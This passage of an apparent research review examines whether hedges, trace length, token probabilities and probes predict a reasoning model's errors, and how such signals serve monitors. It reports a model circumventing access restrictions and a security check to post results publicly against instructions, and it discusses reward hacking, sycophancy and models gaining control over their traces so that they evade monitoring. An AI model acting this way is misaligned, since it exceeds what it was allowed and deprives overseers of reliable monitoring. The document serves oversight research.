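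Token probabilities are also more informative about the question at the beginning of a trace and about the attempt at the end. Zhou and colleagues measured the gap in log probability between the most probable token and the twentieth, averaged over each trace. Given two questions with different success rates, this measure picked the one with the higher rate 74% of the time. Among attempts at the same question, its AUROC was 0.615, compared with 0.532 for an entropy measure. The first 1,000 tokens ranked questions about as well as longer stretches did, but short openings could hardly distinguish attempts at the same question. The tokens of the final answer distinguished these attempts best, but their AUROC still averaged only 0.633.

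The contrast between questions and attempts is partly due to questions that a model got right on every attempt or wrong on every attempt. When the researchers excluded these, the 74% fell to 67%. That is still higher than the within-question figure, but the difference could be due to chance.

The main evidence for a signal early in an attempt comes from *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. The paper tested Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters, on made-up logic questions where the model uses a few facts and rules to decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The probe used the hidden states for the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and the test included only answers that had not stated a conclusion by then.

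Difficulty explained much of the probe's success across questions. A baseline combining token probabilities with six facts about the question, such as the number of proof steps, had an AUROC of 0.681, almost the same as the probe's 0.683. Adding the hidden states to this baseline raised the AUROC to 0.734, but the 95% interval for the gain just included zero.

When comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question, however, the probe clearly beat guessing. It scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, with an interval from 64% to 83%. Token probabilities and the facts about the question did so in 52%. In a later check on all 237 available pairs, the probe scored the right answer higher in 71%. Difficulty cannot explain this, because both answers in a pair are to the same question.

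Timing may explain much of the probe's accuracy. In 78% of the pairs, the final answer came earlier in the wrong attempt than in the right one. The probe was correct in 76% of those pairs but in only 52% of the others. It seems to have picked up signs that the model was about to answer too soon. Waiting for both answers and choosing the later one would have been right more often than the probe.

A classifier based on word frequencies in the prompt and the same 48 tokens chose correctly in 75% of the 73 pairs, and a small language model trained on that text did so in 72%. So in the clearest case of early hidden states tracking an attempt, the attempt's wording tracked it about equally well. The probe's result may not extend far. It chose correctly in 53% of pairs on GSM8K and 57% with another version of the model, and either figure could be chance.

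Yuan and colleagues also found that error readings in ordinary chat models were higher for wrong attempts than for correct attempts at the same problem, equivalent to AUROCs of roughly 0.54 to 0.69. They did not find this in their distilled reasoning model.

### The same test for hedges and length

Few studies of surface features have compared attempts at the same problem, and even fewer have also kept the model the same. The largest is Lee, Queen and Zou (2026), in *ReasonOps*. They collected about 33,000 traces from 12 reasoning models on 586 problems and sorted the openings of sentences into seven kinds of move. One kind begins with phrases such as "wait", another with phrases such as "alternatively, perhaps", and another draws a conclusion. The table sets their results beside those of other studies:

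| Surface feature | Study | Same problem? | Same model? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace length | *ShorterBetter* | Yes | Yes | Wrong attempts longer on average |
| Trace length | Lee and colleagues | Yes | No | AUROC 0.51–0.55 |
| Passages opening with "wait" | Lee and colleagues | Yes | No | AUROC 0.60 |
| Order of the seven moves | Lee and colleagues | Yes | No | AUROC 0.70 |
| "Wait", "hmm" and similar words | Wang | Yes | Adjusted for | More in wrong attempts on one of two tasks |
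| Words in the first 48 tokens | *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* | Yes | Yes | 75% of pairs correct on logic questions |
| Share of sentences with a hedge | Vanhoyweghen and colleagues | No | Yes | AUROC about 0.54–0.65 |
| Hedges in short answers | Sadi and colleagues | No | No | AUROC 0.56 |

Length tracks the attempt when the model is held fixed, at least on average. The near-chance result from Lee and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because combining models can hide each model's tendency to write more when it fails. This can happen if one model writes long traces and is usually right, while another writes short ones and is often wrong.

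Mixing traces from different models can also make a feature look better than it is. Together, the moves and opening phrases identified, with an AUROC of 0.987, which of the 12 models had written a trace. Part of a classifier's 0.70 could therefore come from recognizing the style of the stronger models, just as part could come from recognizing the difficulty of the question.

Hesitation also seems to mean different things on easy and hard problems. The balance between decisive and hesitant moves predicted which traces were right with an AUROC of 0.76 on problems that more than two thirds of the models solved, but only 0.48 on problems that fewer than a third solved. Hesitation is unusual on easy problems and suggests that something has gone wrong, but on hard problems it is common even in successful attempts.

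Little research has tested hedges in the strict sense. The "wait" results and the inserted-error experiment by Kou and colleagues concern self-correction more than hedging. Tao and colleagues and Sadi and colleagues did study hedges in finished answers, but both studies compared answers to different questions, so the difficulty of the questions could account for their results.

Althoubi had eight attempts at every problem but reported pooled AUROCs for length and hedges. The study also weighted each attempt's vote on the answer by confidence signals, including length and hedging, which comes closer to a within-problem test. Weighted voting was not significantly better than an ordinary majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and question set.

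This is weak evidence against the signals, because a weighted vote can pick the wrong answer even when the weights are informative. Zhou and colleagues describe a case where four attempts give the same wrong answer and one gives the right answer. Even if the right attempt has a weight of 2 and each wrong one has a weight of 1, the wrong answer wins by 4 to 2. In Althoubi's study, weighting changed the outcome only 1.5% of the time, and the weighted vote was right in 56% of those cases.

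### What a sound test needs

To show that a signal tracks the attempt, a study needs several attempts at each problem by one model with the same settings. A study with only one attempt per problem can at most show that the signal improves on a baseline based only on the question. That baseline should include the question's topic and expected difficulty as well as its length. A probe on the model's hidden state before it starts writing would be an even stronger baseline.

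The number of problems matters more than the number of attempts, because attempts at the same problem resemble one another. Bulut's within-problem test had 5,632 attempts but only 22 problems. Researchers should therefore calculate intervals by resampling whole problems. They should also keep all attempts at a problem in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise, a probe can match a test attempt to training attempts at the same problem and base its prediction on their outcomes.

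A probe meant to tell right from wrong attempts at the same problem should also be trained on that comparison. In a training set that pools many problems, right and wrong answers may differ almost entirely in how hard their problems are, so a probe that fails within a single problem may have learned only to detect difficulty. The results from He and colleagues show how much difference the training can make.

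To show that a signal gives early warning, researchers must also check that the text read so far doesn't already contain the answer. Earlier versions of *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* described a probe as "strictly pre-answer" because it stopped at the line for the final answer. A later audit found that 56% of the usable answers had already stated the correct conclusion by then. The probe could have been checking a stated answer instead of forecasting one, so the newer test stops at 48 tokens and excludes attempts that already contain an answer by then.

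### When knowing the difficulty is enough

A signal of difficulty can be enough to decide which questions need more work. For example, a system can pass hard questions to a stronger model without determining whether the weaker model's latest attempt succeeded. Zhou and colleagues used token probabilities from the first 1,000 tokens to decide how many attempts to make at each question, up to 256. This used 82% fewer tokens than making 256 attempts every time, while the accuracy of a majority vote fell only from 78.7% to 78.4%.

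A score that tracks only difficulty can also help a reviewer with a large batch of answers. In the two-question example, checking every answer to the hard question would find nine of the ten wrong answers. But the score couldn't pick out the one right answer to that question, and the wrong answer to the easy question would get the same high score as the nine right ones. The person who received that wrong answer would learn only that the model gets this question right 90% of the time. To find out that this answer was wrong, they would need a signal that varies between attempts at the same question, or they would have to check the answer itself.

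## How useful are text features for overseeing models?

Anyone who oversees a language model in regular use has far more outputs than they can check, so they need a way to choose which ones to check. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as the degree to which we can tell what it is doing and whether it is functioning as intended. This covers both mistakes and unauthorised actions, and a text feature that helps detect one may be useless for detecting the other.

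### What an overseer might want to know

An overseer looking for wrong answers can use any signal that tends to rank them above right ones. Checking the answers ranked highest by even a weak signal, such as hedging or trace length, will find more errors than checking the same number at random.

To decide which questions to pass to a person or a stronger model, the overseer needs to know how much the help would improve the answer. Suppose a small model gets one question right 20% of the time and a larger model gets it right 25% of the time, while their rates on another question are 60% and 95%. The small model would probably hedge more and write a longer trace on the first question, because that question is harder for it. But sending the second question to the larger model raises the chance of a right answer by 35 percentage points, compared with 5 for the first.

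Text can also help an overseer decide when to stop a model's reasoning. Most of the traces that Cheng and colleagues studied contained only one distinct answer, so an overseer could have stopped them when that answer first appeared without changing the result or needing to know how confident the model was. In the remaining traces, stopping at the first answer could have prevented a correction. A probe can sometimes allow an overseer to stop even earlier, before the text contains any answer.

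Signs of uncertainty are much less useful for noticing misconduct, because a model can be quite sure how to do something it should not do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for long periods. When earlier models ran into access restrictions, they stopped and returned to the user, but this one often kept looking for a way around them. In one test, it spent an hour finding a way to post its results publicly, despite instructions to post them only to Slack. A monitor that looks for hesitation may miss behaviour like this. In another case, the model openly described in its reasoning trace how it was getting around a security check, so someone reading the trace for its content could have caught it.

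### Access, cost and transfer

The table compares four kinds of monitor. The entries are generalizations, and individual methods vary.

| Monitor | Access needed | Cost per output | Labelled examples | Transfer to new tasks | Ease of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple text features | Text | Almost none | Enough to learn what is normal for the model and task | Often poor, as with length | Easy, since a reviewer can see the words |
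| Language model reading the text | Text | A second model reads the whole output | None or a few | Mixed | Can point to a passage, but its reasons may be wrong |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities or weights | Almost none while the model writes | Enough to set a cutoff | Uneven, and padding changes the values | Hard, since a number gives no reason |
| Probe | Hidden states | Very little after training | Often hundreds or more for each model | From near chance to good | Hard, for the same reason |

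Probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed the hidden states. A linear probe on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B does 4,096 multiplications per token, compared with about 8 billion for the model itself. The probe adds about one part in two million to the computation, while a second model of the same size would roughly double it. Collecting the hidden states and labelling the training examples also take some work.

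This difference matters at large scale. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) mentions an Anthropic investigation of 481 million transcripts. If each transcript averaged 2,000 tokens, which is probably a low estimate, a second model would have to read about 960 billion tokens. Goodfire calls this approach slow and prohibitively expensive, but it sells tools for examining model internals, so it has a commercial interest in the alternative.

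Goodfire's probes detect reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended. The researchers used simple, made-up code examples to find a direction for reward hacking in the hidden states, as Ji and colleagues had done for expressed doubt. Goodfire reports that the probes worked well beyond their training data and caught cases that language models reading the reasoning traces had missed. It found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs by three open-weight models on three tests, but it counted a broad range of behaviour as reward hacking, including reasoning about hidden tests and copying solutions from memory.

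Whether probes improve a text-based monitor depends on the property being predicted and on how good the monitor is. Even when a probe only slightly outperforms a text baseline, as in the mathematics tests by Subhnil and colleagues, combining the two can improve predictions.

### Nine hard tests for readers of traces

In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues published nine tests of what information various methods can extract from reasoning traces, most of which Qwen3-32B wrote. One test is to predict whether the model will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. Others are to detect whether a hint changed the model's answer, or whether the model rarely gives that answer.

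The researchers determined the correct labels by running the models repeatedly, so the labels don't depend on anyone's reading of the text. For the stopping test, they continued each partial trace 50 times and kept only those where at least 45 continuations agreed. They also balanced the examples by length, so a method couldn't succeed just by guessing that long traces were nearly finished.

They compared probes and a classifier based on word frequencies with GPT-5.2, which they prompted to read the trace with either no examples or a handful. On seven of the tests, they used this score:

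score = share of positives caught × share of negatives cleared

A method that correctly identifies 80% of positives and 70% of negatives scores 0.56. Random guessing scores 0.25, and giving the same answer every time scores 0.

The probes and word-frequency classifiers did better than GPT-5.2 on six of the nine tests. The stopping test had one of the largest gaps. Every type of probe had an AUROC above 0.90 when trained on other subjects and tested on mathematics puzzles. GPT-5.2 did worse than guessing because it nearly always predicted that the model would stop. With one version of the prompt, it predicted this for every trace, although only half were about to end.

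A published trace shows why a reader might make this mistake. Qwen worked out that the answer to a counting problem was 16, then checked it 13 times without changing it. It repeatedly concluded that the answer was 16 and then wrote "But wait".

Another test directly measures how unsettled a model is. At the end of each sentence in a trace, Ivanova and colleagues forced Qwen to answer and calculated the entropy of its probabilities for the options. Each method estimated that entropy from the trace up to that point. The table reports R², which is 1 for perfect estimates, 0 for estimates no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. It also includes the hint test, which uses the score above. "Familiar" questions resemble those the researchers used to train and tune the methods.

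| Method | Hint, familiar | Hint, unfamiliar | Entropy, familiar | Entropy, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no examples | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.25 | −1.64 |
| Word frequencies | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.15 | Below 0 |
| Attention probe | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.42 | −0.88 |

On unfamiliar questions, every method estimated entropy less accurately than using the average would have. Ivanova and colleagues suggest that the methods may have detected a real signal but put it on the wrong scale. Average entropy was about 0.03 on a set of reading-comprehension questions and 0.45 on a set of varied reasoning problems, so a method tuned to one range will be far off in the other even if it ranks the sentences correctly. Liu and Cohan found a similar problem with hedges, where the confidence that "probably" indicated depended on the kind of question.

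The model's later reports of confidence were also very hard to predict. In one example, both traces concluded that a student should confess to a teacher about missed homework. When the researchers then asked Qwen how confident it was, its ratings averaged 9.67 out of 10 after one trace and 6.87 after the other. The trace with the lower rating described the student from the outside and only leaned towards confessing. No method scored above 0.48 at predicting whether a trace would raise or lower the rating, even on familiar questions, and all were near chance or worse on unfamiliar ones. This may be partly because Qwen could see its earlier answer but not the trace when it gave the rating, so the trace could affect the rating only through the answer.

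These results don't show that counting words is generally better than having a capable model read the trace. The researchers chose tests on which GPT-5.2 did badly with unfamiliar material, to encourage methods that go beyond reading. The trained methods also learned from far more examples, more than 3,700 in one case. Some of the gap came from badly chosen cutoffs. In a test of whether Gemma 3 27B would give up and issue a command to delete itself, probes had the best scores, but their AUROCs, which don't depend on a cutoff, were similar to those of GPT-5.2's confidence ratings.

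Unlike a word count, a capable reader can also check the work. In an early version of the hint test, some hints pointed to wrong answers, and language-model readers reached AUROCs above 0.96, often just by checking whether the answer was right. The researchers then made every hint correct to remove this shortcut. But when an overseer wants to find errors, the reader should check the answer.

In one test, uncertainty did help to detect bad behaviour. Users stated an opinion about a moral dilemma, and the task was to detect whether the model had adopted that opinion only because the user held it. Entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.83 when the researchers moved to a different task, about as good as the best methods. A model seems more likely to adopt a user's opinion when it is uncertain. But Ivanova and colleagues point out that their labels may therefore partly capture ordinary uncertainty rather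 than a distinct habit of flattery.

### How people misread model text

People are used to reading text by other people, who usually choose their words to inform. Boppana and colleagues compare this with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which good communicators follow maxims. In their view, a monitor that reads reasoning traces is at best a cooperative listener to a model that isn't a cooperative speaker. Training may reward the model for right answers without rewarding it for telling a reader when it settled on them.

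Plain, fluent answers can mislead readers. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou concluded that people rely too much on overconfident models across languages. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, a reader who assumed the model knew the answer whenever it didn't hedge would have been wrong two times in five.

Even when a model hedges, readers may disagree about how much doubt the hedge expresses. An overseer can avoid some of this confusion by replacing the hedge with a measured rate, such as how often the model's similar answers have been wrong.

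Long reasoning could mislead readers in the opposite direction. Someone who takes a long trace as a sign of care, as they might with a person, would tend to trust incorrect attempts on tasks like Wang's visual puzzles, where models wrote more when they failed. This is an inference from how models write, since none of the studies described here tested how people react to long traces.

### When errors are rare

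Even a fairly good flag raises mostly false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong, and a flag catches 40% of the wrong ones while also marking 5% of the right ones. It catches 80 errors and raises 490 false alarms, so only 14% of the flagged outputs are actually wrong. In general,

share of flags that are right = ec / (ec + (1 − e)f)

where e is the error rate, c is the share of errors caught and f is the false-alarm rate. If 20% of the outputs were wrong instead of 2%, the same flag would catch 800 errors with 400 false alarms, and 67% of its flags would be right.

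This hypothetical flag is better than most of the text features in earlier sections. Its AUROC would be about 0.84 if its scores for errors and non-errors had roughly bell-shaped distributions with equal spread. A feature with an AUROC of 0.65, similar to hedging in DeepSeek-R1's mathematics traces, would catch only about 14% of errors at the same false-alarm rate. Of its 517 flags, 27, or about 5%, would mark real errors.

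A flag that is usually wrong can still save a lot of work. A reviewer who checks the 570 outputs marked by the first flag will find one error for every seven checks, compared with one in 50 when choosing at random. The flag is much less useful for ruling out errors, because 120 remain among the 9,430 unflagged outputs, a rate of 1.3%, which is not much lower than the original 2%.

Combining signals can reduce either the misses or the false alarms. The next table adds a second flag that is just as accurate as the first, and then a more careful reviewer who confirms 90% of real errors and 10% of false alarms:

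| Rule | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 80 | 490 | 14% |
| Either of two flags | 128 | 956 | 12% |
| Both flags | 32 | 25 | 57% |
| One flag, then careful reviewer | 72 | 49 | 60% |

The figures for two flags assume that the flags make their mistakes independently. But hedges, length and probes may all respond to the same hard questions. Two such flags would tend to catch the same errors and raise the same false alarms, so combining them would change the results much less than it does in the table.

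The last row shows why an overseer might use a monitor that needs little compute to select cases for one that needs more. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that starts with probes, followed by a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, an automated investigation and a response by people. The system detects misaligned and unauthorized behaviour and doesn't test uncertainty cues, but the same arithmetic applies.

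A monitor that catches almost everything can still burden reviewers with false alarms. The news site OpenTools, in *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, describes a study in which language models caught about 98% of reward hacking in agents' logs. It also reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so only 40% of the alarms were correct.

Misses are harder to count than false alarms because someone has to search the unflagged outputs for them. In the invented example, a random check of 1,000 unflagged outputs would find about 13 errors, which would be consistent with anywhere from about 65 to 210 missed errors in total. The trade publication IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI acknowledged it could not yet confidently measure how much a monitor missed in open-ended real use. The monitor reads reasoning traces and passes only apparent problems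 to people.

### When training changes what a cue means

A cue that is informative when researchers first measure it can stop being informative after further training. Suppose 30% of a model's wrong answers contain a hedge, compared with 10% of its right ones. If the developer then penalizes hedges, the model can avoid the penalty by making fewer errors or, usually much more easily, by leaving out the hedges. If hedges then appear in only 1% of both right and wrong answers, the model may make as many errors as before, but hedges no longer help anyone find them.

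Training can remove a cue without anyone intending it. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested gave hedged answers lower scores, and training Gemma to prefer calm responses nearly eliminated its expressions of frustration. Using a cue only to choose which outputs to check doesn't change the model. But if the developer discards the flagged outputs and trains the next model on the rest, that model will learn from text in which the cue is rarer, whether or not it makes fewer errors.

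In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that reasoning traces offer an unusual opportunity to look for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but that this monitoring will miss some misbehaviour and may be fragile. They recommend using it alongside other safety methods and ask developers to consider the effect of their decisions on monitoring.

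Evidence from late 2026 supports that concern. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured monitorability indirectly, by how well models reason without writing a trace and how far they can control what their traces contain. Better text prediction and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a trace, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over the trace. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracked the properties that make models monitorable in UK AISI's tests of new systems, and found that many were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

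Both trends that OpenAI describes could also weaken uncertainty cues. A model that can solve a problem without a trace has less need to write out its false starts, and one with more control over its trace can write confidently even when it is internally uncertain. But neither study measured hedges or self-corrections, so it is unclear how quickly those cues would become less useful.

Probes have the same weakness if a developer includes their readings in the reward, because the model could learn to change the hidden states that the probe reads without changing its behaviour. But training can make a cue more informative if the reward depends on the cue's accuracy, as in the method of Liu, Caciularu and colleagues. In either case, a developer can check whether a cue still works by measuring its AUROC on newly labelled outputs after each round of training.
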